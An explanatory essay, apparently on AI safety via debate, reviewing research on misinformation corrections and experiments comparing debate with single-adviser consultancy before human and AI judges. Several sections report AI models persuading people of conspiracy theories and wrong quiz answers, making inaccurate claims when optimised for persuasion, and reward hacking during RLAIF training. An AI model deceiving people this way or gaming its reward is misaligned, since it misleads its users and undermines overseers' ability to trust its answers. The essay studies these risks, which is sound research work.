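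From the start, a debate judge tries to work out what is true, so repetition should be a weak tactic. The reversal is less reassuring, because each side in a debate tells the judge that the other's claims are false. If calling a statement false makes it less believable, a dishonest debater can make true statements less believable too.

A more serious worry used to be that corrections might strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken, which is called the backfire effect. People can hold a cherished belief more firmly after someone challenges it, or the correction can make the falsehood more familiar by repeating it. If either were common, an honest debater might do best to ignore a lie.

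Neither form seems to be common. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) call the first "fairly rare" in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. Their view carries extra weight because the group includes both Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics in the dispute over science. They agree that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes that researchers have failed to replicate the second form.

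Repeating a false claim while correcting it may even help people give it up. Wong and colleagues review several experiments in which people relied less on a false claim when the correction reminded them of it first, probably because the reminder makes the conflict between the two accounts obvious. In their own eye-tracking study of 74 students reading news stories, better readers were better at giving up a retracted claim. An honest debater can therefore quote a lie before refuting it, which makes the debate easier to follow, without much fear of spreading the lie.

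### From leftover belief to a wrong verdict

Debate depends on whether the judge picks the right side, and a judge can do that while still partly believing the other one. In the earlier example, belief in the falsehood was 4 out of 10 after the correction. If the judge votes for whichever answer seems more likely, the dishonest debater needs a rating above 5 to win, so the 2 points of persistence don't change the verdict.

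Judges differ, however, so suppose their beliefs follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 2. The correction effect is then *d* = 1.5 and the persistence effect *d* = 1, fairly close to the 2017 estimates. Of judges who heard the falsehood and no correction, 84% would vote for it. Of those who heard both, 31% would, compared with 7% of those who had never heard the falsehood. The correction prevents most of the wrong verdicts, but the leftover belief still makes them more than four times as common as among judges who never heard the falsehood. With the persistence effect that Walter and Tukachinsky found, only 8% of the judges who heard both would vote for it.

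So it matters a great deal which meta-analysis is more accurate. But no debate could achieve the 7%, because the judge has to hear the false answer to choose between the two. It is fairer to compare debate with a dishonest adviser whom nobody contradicts, and on these numbers debate does much better.

Continued influence may not favour liars, because the same psychology should protect a true statement from a dishonest rebuttal. The fire and the dead fish are both fictional, and the "falsehood" in each story is simply the statement that a later message withdraws. If so, the advantage goes to whichever debater makes a claim first, and debating each question twice with the order reversed, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would divide it equally. These experiments can't confirm this because their retractions are always accurate. The liar also has more freedom to choose a claim that will keep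 its influence after correction, such as one that neatly explains everything the judge has been told.

The leftover belief does the most harm when the case is close. Suppose the honest evidence is mixed, and a judge who never heard the lie would rate the false answer at 4. If the leftover belief adds two points, the rating rises to 6 and the dishonest debater wins, even though the judge accepts and remembers the refutation. Close cases are presumably common on difficult questions, where debates are most useful.

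A judge who already believes the falsehood is a different problem. If corrections to real-world misinformation really are 60% less effective, a correction that would have lowered belief by 3 points lowers it by only 1.2. Belief goes from 7 to 5.8, and the judge still votes for the lie. An experimenter would correctly report that the correction had worked. The 2023 meta-analysis found that corrections did worst on politically polarised subjects, where prior beliefs tend to be strong. (How much judges' prior beliefs affect actual debates between AI systems is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

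The warehouse fire suggests a third way for the liar to win. Johnson and Seifert's students would have made good judges of whether the closet contained gas cylinders, since almost all of them remembered that it didn't. They would have made worse judges of whether the insurer should pay. After the correction, they still gave at least as many answers that fitted careless storage as answers that fitted anything else. Johnson and Seifert mention a similar finding about jurors, who remember an instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence and are influenced by it anyway. (Inadmissible evidence can be true, so this isn't always a mistake.)

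The danger therefore depends on what the judge has to decide at the end. If the debaters narrow their dispute about the insurance to whether the closet was empty, the judge only has to remember that it was. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* instead gave a probability for each answer, which encourages them to draw on everything they have heard, including claims they know are false.

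## Does a rebuttal work better when it comes in the same exchange?

The students who read about the warehouse fire got one short correction and couldn't ask about it. In a debate, the judge hears a reply to a falsehood almost at once. The reply can address whatever made the falsehood convincing, and the debater can try again in later turns if it fails. Experiments on public discussions and on conversations with AI come closer to these conditions.

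### Answering a science denier

Broadcasters often give equal time to a scientist and a science denier, which Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) call false balance. Their paper, *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, discusses having journalists weight each position by its evidence, for instance by inviting more scientists. AI debate can't use this remedy because nobody knows in advance which side has the better evidence.

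In 2019 two of these psychologists published six online experiments on what a scientist can achieve in such a discussion. The 1,773 participants heard or read an interview with a science denier, about vaccination in five of the experiments and climate change in the other. For some of them, nobody replied. For the rest, an advocate for science replied in one of three ways. If the denier said that a vaccine should be 100% safe, the advocate could:

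- rebut the topic, by describing the vaccine's excellent safety record;
- rebut the technique, by pointing out that the denier was demanding the impossible, since even aspirin isn't completely safe;
- do both.

Rebutting the topic reduced the damage to people's attitudes by *g* = 0.21 and to their intentions, such as planning to get vaccinated, by 0.33. Rebutting the technique reduced each by 0.31. Combining the two kinds of rebuttal had no clear advantage over using one.

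This makes the advocate's job easier than it looks. The researchers sorted arguments against vaccination into five topics and five techniques, which gives 25 combinations, but an advocate who sticks to one kind of rebuttal needs to prepare only five answers. Brandolini's principle is too pessimistic about nonsense this repetitive. (A debater trained to win would have a reason to invent a sixth technique.)

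Still, in five of the six experiments, the discussion tended to leave people less favourable to the scientific position than they had been at the start, even when an advocate replied and had the last word. The researchers advised scientists to take part if the discussion would go ahead anyway, but to refuse if refusing would cancel it.

That is discouraging, but most participants presumably already had a sound, favorable view of vaccines that the denier could weaken. A fairer test for debate is to compare having an advocate present with leaving the denier unanswered, and there the advocate helped by about half a standard deviation. Rebuttals also tended to help most among the people the denier influenced most, such as American conservatives, though this finding came from exploratory analyses. It gives some reason to hope that an immediate reply can influence a prejudiced judge.

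### Warning the audience first

A speaker can also prepare an audience for a falsehood before it arrives. Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weak version of the misleading argument along with its refutation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation made false information less credible (*d* = −0.36) and true information slightly more credible (*d* = 0.20), so on average it didn't cause the general suspicion some researchers had feared. It improved people's ability to tell the two apart only slightly (*d* = 0.20). Only two studies about health measured this ability, and the improvement across them (*d* = 0.06) could have been due to chance.

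Most estimates of the effect of corrections are larger than this, but the studies used different materials, so the difference may not mean that it is better to wait until the falsehood has appeared. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review of research on conspiracy theories that found larger effects for warnings than for corrections. They also report that the effects of inoculation last at least a week, or three months and more with reminders, while one study found corrections still partly effective after up to two years. How long the effects last matters less in a debate, because the judge decides within minutes.

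The designer of a debate could teach judges the common tricks beforehand, but couldn't warn them about a particular falsehood without knowing the answer. A debater who speaks first can warn the judge more specifically about what the opponent will say. But a dishonest debater can use the same method to warn the judge against the truth.

The order of myth and fact within a correction seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared corrections that stated the myth first with corrections that stated the fact first. Among 588 Americans, the order made no difference to general beliefs about climate change, although those who read the fact first gave a higher estimate of how many climate scientists agree that people are causing it (89% against 77%). It made no difference among 1,002 students on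 an online course, or among 99 people who read about subjects such as alcohol and hypnotism. When 197 undergraduates answered questions one or three weeks later, stating the myth first worked slightly better. An honest debater can therefore choose whichever order is clearer. (Whether it helps to be the first of two opposing speakers is a different question.)

### Talking to people who believe conspiracy theories

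Someone who believes a conspiracy theory often knows more about it than the person trying to refute it. Believers may also rely on different evidence, so a general correction can miss what convinced a particular person. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a tailored answer works better. They asked 2,190 American believers to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it, then gave these descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. People in the treatment group argued with the model about their theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while those in the control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

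In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 21% after the argument and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% after the argument and by 3% in the control group. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. Belief fell by about 6 points out of 100 even among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

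This result is remarkable by the standards of research on corrections. It also undermines Brandolini's principle, since the model answered each person's evidence in detail almost immediately. Getting people to accept the answer was still hard. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the believers had been judges choosing the more likely answer, nearly three quarters would still have voted for the conspiracy theory.

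The model also benefited from decades of work by human debunkers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested how it would do without that help. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 participants, and another within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. In both experiments, a conversation about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, roughly half the reduction in the earlier 2024 study. The people and theories were different, so the comparison is loose, but a smaller effect is what one would expect if human debunkers had already done part of the work of refuting the old theories. Little was known about Trump's attacker, and the model relied more on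 urging caution and asking questions.

These experiments also compared a conversation with a plain list of the available facts. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. Evidence was mixed on whether it made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about later events.

Other replications have varied the subject and the setting. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, in an experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed one. ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian group that counters misinformation, summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which the conversations worked whether or not people thought they were talking to a human. Nautilus magazine describes a follow-up in which the researchers told participants that the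 AI would try to change their minds and that they should try to change its mind. The results were much the same. This matters for debate because a judge always knows that both debaters are trying to win.

However, a live exchange may help whoever is speaking, not only someone arguing for the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues, most of which have no agreed right answer. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

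### The same model argues for the falsehood

Testing whether truth has an advantage requires giving both sides an equally able speaker. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the models moved average belief in the direction they argued. The models were allowed to lie except in the last row.

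| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the models could lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. (A seventh arrangement, with GPT-5.2, was of little use for this comparison because the model usually argued against the theory, whichever side it was asked to argue.) In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

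In an experiment with quiz questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have swayed people almost as much when it lied as when it told the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to talk them into the right or the wrong one. They gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. That gap makes the truth look much more persuasive, but people often know the right answer already. If people would have got 70% right on their own, Claude added about 19 percentage points to the right answers when it was truthful and 16 to the wrong answers when it was lying.

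The human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, succeeded 85% of the time when telling the truth and 35% when lying. Replacing them with Claude raised the liar's success rate by 10 percentage points and the truth-teller's by only 3.5. The difference may not mean much, because the truth-teller had less room to improve, but it is a mildly bad sign for debate, which puts machines on both sides.

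If the advantage of truth comes from what the listener already knows, it should disappear on questions that people find hard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 reasoning questions on which students had scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Truthful models were more persuasive than lying ones only when people were already very confident in their answers. A judge in a debate about something too hard to check will seldom be that confident, or at least shouldn't be.

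The participants also failed to notice which models were unreliable unless they were told the correct answers. Each talked to a model about five questions. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently truthful model 67% of the time and a consistently false one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the truthful model 38% of the time and the false one 48%. A judge can't get such feedback on a question whose answer nobody knows, so the opposing debater has to make up for its absence.

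Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told everyone who had heard the model argue for a conspiracy theory that it had misled them, then had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. They did this for ethical reasons, but it was the closest thing to an opposing debater in these experiments. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Unlike the audience for the vaccine discussions, these people ended up better off than if they had heard neither side.

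Their belief still fell by less than the 12.1 points seen in people who had heard only the case against a theory. The difference of about 6 points looks like the continued influence of the lie, and the same comparison in the second experiment gives about 10. The comparison is rough because the second conversation concentrated on correcting particular false claims. The average participant had started at about 55 out of 100 and finished at about 49, so a vote between the two answers might have been nearly even. These conditions strongly favored the correction, since the researchers announced who had lied and the liar had no chance to reply.

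### What an opponent could expose

Making a model more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the political conversations in their study and found that models persuaded people best when they supplied many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, but reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o. When a second model, trained to predict what would change people's minds, chose each reply, open models became 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

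The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to say a lot runs out of things it knows. If so, an honest debater with plenty of true things to say loses little persuasiveness by not lying.

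An opponent could also exploit the errors. In the average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions it made 22.1, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Under the rule that one flaw is enough to win, each error would have given an opponent a chance to win. But the only other participant was a member of the public, who probably couldn't identify the errors and had nothing to gain by doing so.

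None of these experiments rewarded a second speaker for exposing the first one's mistakes. The vaccine advocates read from a script, and the denier never answered them. Nearly all the conversations with AI had a single machine speaker, and the copy that corrected the conspiracy theories got no reward for doing so. So the experiments can't show whether a liar would be more careful against an opponent looking for errors, or whether the opponent's objections would hold up after the liar replied.

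The last row of the table suggests what such an opponent might achieve. If the opponent caught false statements so reliably that lying never helped, the dishonest debater would have to mislead the judge with true ones. The researchers asked roughly this of GPT-4o when they told it to use only accurate claims. With that instruction, it moved people 4.6 points toward the conspiracy theory instead of 11.9, but part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, and the truth had an advantage of about 3 points. To gain more than that, an honest debater would have to explain why a set of true statements is misleading, as with the argument about carbon dioxide on Mars.

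## Does the truthful side win debates before human judges?

Researchers have also run experiments in which two opponents answer each other and a person picks the winner. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy measures how persuasive a liar is when nobody replies. The earliest experiments used a different comparison and found that debate did not help the judge.

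### Debates about science fiction stories

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, the writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters each, and picked out one to three quotations. Then 194 people chose between the two answers. They had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

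One question asked what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended it quoted a line about how he would have preferred a more tangible reward. The quotation is genuine, and a hurried reader could easily accept it as support for the wrong answer.

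The writers never saw each other's arguments, so they couldn't respond to them. A follow-up by the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first clear success. The stories were similar, but this time only the debaters could open them. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 4 times in 100 if the methods were equally good). Some questions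 were ambiguous, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human speakers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When GPT-4 was a lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer, it misled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers, so an opponent had little to correct. Newer models are much better at arguing for falsehoods, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed, so this result is probably out of date.

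Khan and colleagues (2024) later had AI models debate about a text hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate beat consultancy in these experiments, human judges benefited substantially, and judges did better when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

### What a verified quotation does

When the judge can't read the story but software verifies the debaters' quotations, every part of refutation is easy. If Alice lies that the pilot dies in the last scene, Bob knows it's a lie and where to look, because he has read the story. He can refute her by quoting a sentence in which the pilot takes the train home. The judge doesn't have to trust Bob, because the software guarantees that the sentence is in the story. As with the pixels in the MNIST experiment, debaters can choose which quotations to show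 but can't fake them.

Quotations can't be the whole explanation, however, because the lone human advisers quoted more of the story than the debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), and their judges were less accurate. A dishonest adviser can quote at length and leave out the one sentence that matters. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent supplies that evidence without being asked.

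The researchers also looked for the causes of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could reply to the other. Requiring a second round would prevent mistakes of that kind, and they aren't evidence that the lies were hard to refute, since the honest debater had no chance to refute them.

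Many questions can't be settled by quoting a text, such as whether a dam will hold or whether an AI agent's research results are sound. Disputed public claims have plenty of documents about them, but a verified quotation proves only that a document contains those words, and a judge who distrusts the source has little reason to change their mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found in experiments with AI judges that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently improve on asking the judge directly.

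### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have opinions. They recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and asked them about claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim for three rounds, using reference sources that the researchers supplied. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

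The average for consultancy hides a large difference between honest and dishonest advisers. The table separates them, for this experiment and for the human speakers in the story experiment. (The 88% assumes equal numbers of honest and dishonest advisers, and the COVID-19 figures for advisers combine results that Rahman and colleagues give for smaller groups.)

| Judge's accuracy | Before anyone spoke | Dishonest adviser alone | Debate | Honest adviser alone |
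|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | about 50% | 60% | 84% | about 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | about 62% | 37% | 70% | 84% |

In the story experiment, giving a dishonest adviser an honest opponent raised judges' accuracy by 24 points, while giving an honest adviser a dishonest opponent lowered it by only about 4. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to measuring debate's premise, but it is rough because judges in consultancies knew their adviser might be lying and discounted what they heard.

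The COVID-19 results are less impressive. An honest adviser working alone raised judges' accuracy by 22 points and a dishonest one lowered it by 24, so neither was clearly more persuasive. A debate between the two raised accuracy by about 7 points. The debaters could cite sources, but judges apparently found these less decisive than a sentence from the story.

The judges' general views on COVID-19 mattered less than one might expect. Sceptics' accuracy started at 62.0%, only about two points below the others', and both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The claims were specific, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, and a sceptic may well judge that correctly. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of prejudice than its design suggests. Among the sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy (69.0% against 64.3%) could be due to chance.

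A judge's confidence in the particular answer was a better sign of whether they would resist correction. When a judge's first answer was wrong, a debate corrected it 62% of the time if the judge had been less than 40% confident, but only 33% of the time if the judge had been at least 70% confident. Judges also stayed overconfident. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after a consultancy and 0.231 after a debate, so even after a debate their stated confidence was only slightly more useful than always saying 50%.

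### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people on technology that most of them knew little about. Participants first gave their general belief on a topic, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could fly reliably faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants had the right general belief.

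Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges who answered a question, read a debate and then answered it again. Among 80 judges who questioned a single adviser instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6% is not far above chance, and with 92 judges the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

The judges' changes of mind are stronger evidence than the final score. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the debates had merely unsettled people, those proportions should have been similar. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The consultancy judges started ten points higher, and the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

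The next table divides the judges by their general belief.

| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Debate helped people with the wrong general belief most, but more than half of them still voted for the falsehood, as one would expect from research on corrections. They also had more room to improve, and neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

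The rules may have made the dishonest debater's job unusually hard. The researchers required it to argue consistently from the false general belief, so in the example it had to deny that anyone had built a working supersonic airliner. Its opponent could refute this by mentioning Concorde. A debater that could choose its own lie would probably choose one that is harder to refute.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question beforehand. After adjustment for the number of tests, their accuracy did not differ significantly from chance (*p* = 1.0). The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment.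 But the true difference between those two figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is also compatible with no transfer.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. The researchers tested this without a new experiment by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

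The juries' accuracy is about what arithmetic predicts. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the jurors were right roughly 59% of the time after a debate, and if three such people make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Majority voting helps less when jurors share a mistake. When most of a jury had started with the right general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% when most had started with the wrong one.

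After small groups of people who had read a debate discussed it online for three to ten minutes, their accuracy did not improve (it went from 63.0% to 62.2%), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI models as judges

The same study also tested AI judges on its debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without the debates, so they had little room to improve.

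To get around this, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before a debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps to its error may be unpersuaded or may be following its instructions. Rahman and colleagues also instructed AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

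One result from the AI judges seems to contradict debate's premise. After reading a debate, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the verdict. Outnumbered judges whose general belief was true abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those whose general belief was false switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The researchers write that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

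This result is weak evidence against the claim. The difference in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant after adjusting for the judges' confidence (*p* = .22). Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern, with 18.7% abandoning the right answer and 25.8% adopting it. The judges also weren't playing the debate game, since nobody rewarded them for exposing a mistake, and they mostly moved toward the panel's majority view. The researchers did not report a comparable result for people.

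### Detective stories

Liu and colleagues found the 8.6-point effect of rhetorical tricks in debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches in one of four styles: longer than necessary, full of technical language, based on faulty reasoning, or built around the first account of the case that the judge had heard. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

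The estimate comes mainly from comparing debates in which the first speaker used a style with debates in which the second speaker did. The first speaker won 67% of the verdicts when it used a style, 50% when its opponent did, and 71% when neither did. So the styles may have helped the second speaker more than the first, although only 72 people judged the debates without a style. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself.

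The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the styled side and moved none away, so these debates aren't a random sample of styling's effects. Debate also relies on the opponent to tell the judge when an argument is padded or fallacious, but the opponent couldn't do that here because the researchers left its speeches unchanged.

Pointing out the style to judges might well have reduced its effect. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the styled side afterwards had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Few judges could reliably spot a style without help, since 55% thought they had seen biased arguments in the styled debates and 49% thought so in the plain ones.

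The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying for debate than the effect of style. They identified the culprit about 52% of the time across the whole experiment and about 51% of the time in the plain debates, which is roughly what they would have achieved by guessing. These were hard cases, because for each story the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The experiment had no consultancy for comparison, so the debates may have improved on what people would otherwise have thought. But the truthful side had no visible advantage, even though the debaters had the same facts and the chance to reply, and the judges read all of it.

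One of the stories, about a stolen diamond necklace, suggests why. The thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right. Of the 16 who gave another reason, many of whom mentioned the pockets, only 4 were right. (In a story about a missing quarterback, citing physical evidence didn't help.) The colonel's accuser could mislead judges without lying, by making the pockets seem more important than the marks in the carpet. Showing that a true fact matters less than it seems is harder than showing that a statement is false.

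### Who speaks first

Verdicts in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, and it would fit the continued influence effect.

However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may come from the stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 51% in one of the stories where the truthful side spoke second and 29% in the other. This 22-point difference, with no change in speaking order, is as large as the supposed effect of order. Running each story in both speaking orders, as Irving and colleagues proposed for debates in general, would have separated the two explanations.

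*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used both orders and found a very large effect on small AI judges. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, AI judges favoured the second debater, who could see and answer the first. Nobody can yet predict which position will have an advantage without testing the particular judge and format.

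### How far the verdicts test the premise

If debaters were equally persuasive whether they defended the truth or a lie, debate would not change the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 34 points in the debates with verified quotations, 16 in those about technology and 7 in those about COVID-19. All three results support debate's premise, most strongly where the judge could check the evidence most easily. However, they support it only for the lies that the researchers assigned, and the researchers did not search for the lies that are hardest to refute.

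The detective debates count against the premise, at least for questions that depend on how to weigh facts both sides accept. To a lesser extent, so do the debates in which judges read a sound refutation about supersonic flight or some other technology and still voted for the falsehood. In those debates the honest side had presumably found and stated the flaw, and the remaining difficulty was getting the judge to accept it. The two experiments from 2022 are harder to classify because the judges were so rushed and the first experiment gave nobody a chance to reply.

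The effects of style and speaking order show only that judges are imperfect. A trick that works equally well for both sides makes verdicts less reliable without making it easier to lie than to refute a lie. The liar has an advantage only if the trick helps them more than it helps the honest debater, and Liu and colleagues did not report whether the styles helped the accusers of innocent suspects more than the accusers of culprits. If both debaters padded their speeches, the advantage might cancel out, though the judge would have more to read.

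## Does training favour the truthful debater or the persuasive one?

Most of the debaters in those experiments had never practised on their judges, but the premise of debate is about what happens after they have. Suppose Bob wins ten debates, six by pointing out a real mistake and four by sounding authoritative. Training strengthens whatever he did in all ten. He will get better at finding mistakes if that wins more dependably, and Alice will have to make fewer. If sounding authoritative is the more dependable way to win, he will work on his tone instead.

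An early training experiment gave a mildly encouraging answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate about stories that its AI judge couldn't read. After training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate, and the model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it quoted less and repeated itself more, and the judge became no more accurate.

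However, refutation seemed to contribute little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides that were written without seeing the other side's arguments. Judges seem to have benefited mainly from seeing both sides' evidence.

### An opponent for the model in training

Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another AI model scores the answers. RLAIF costs less than human feedback but is prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training earns high scores for bad answers by exploiting systematic errors in the scoring model's judgments.

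In August 2026 the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether an opponent prevents this. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a smaller model judged whether her final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. Alice received the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. One model played both parts and learned from both, while the judge never changed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

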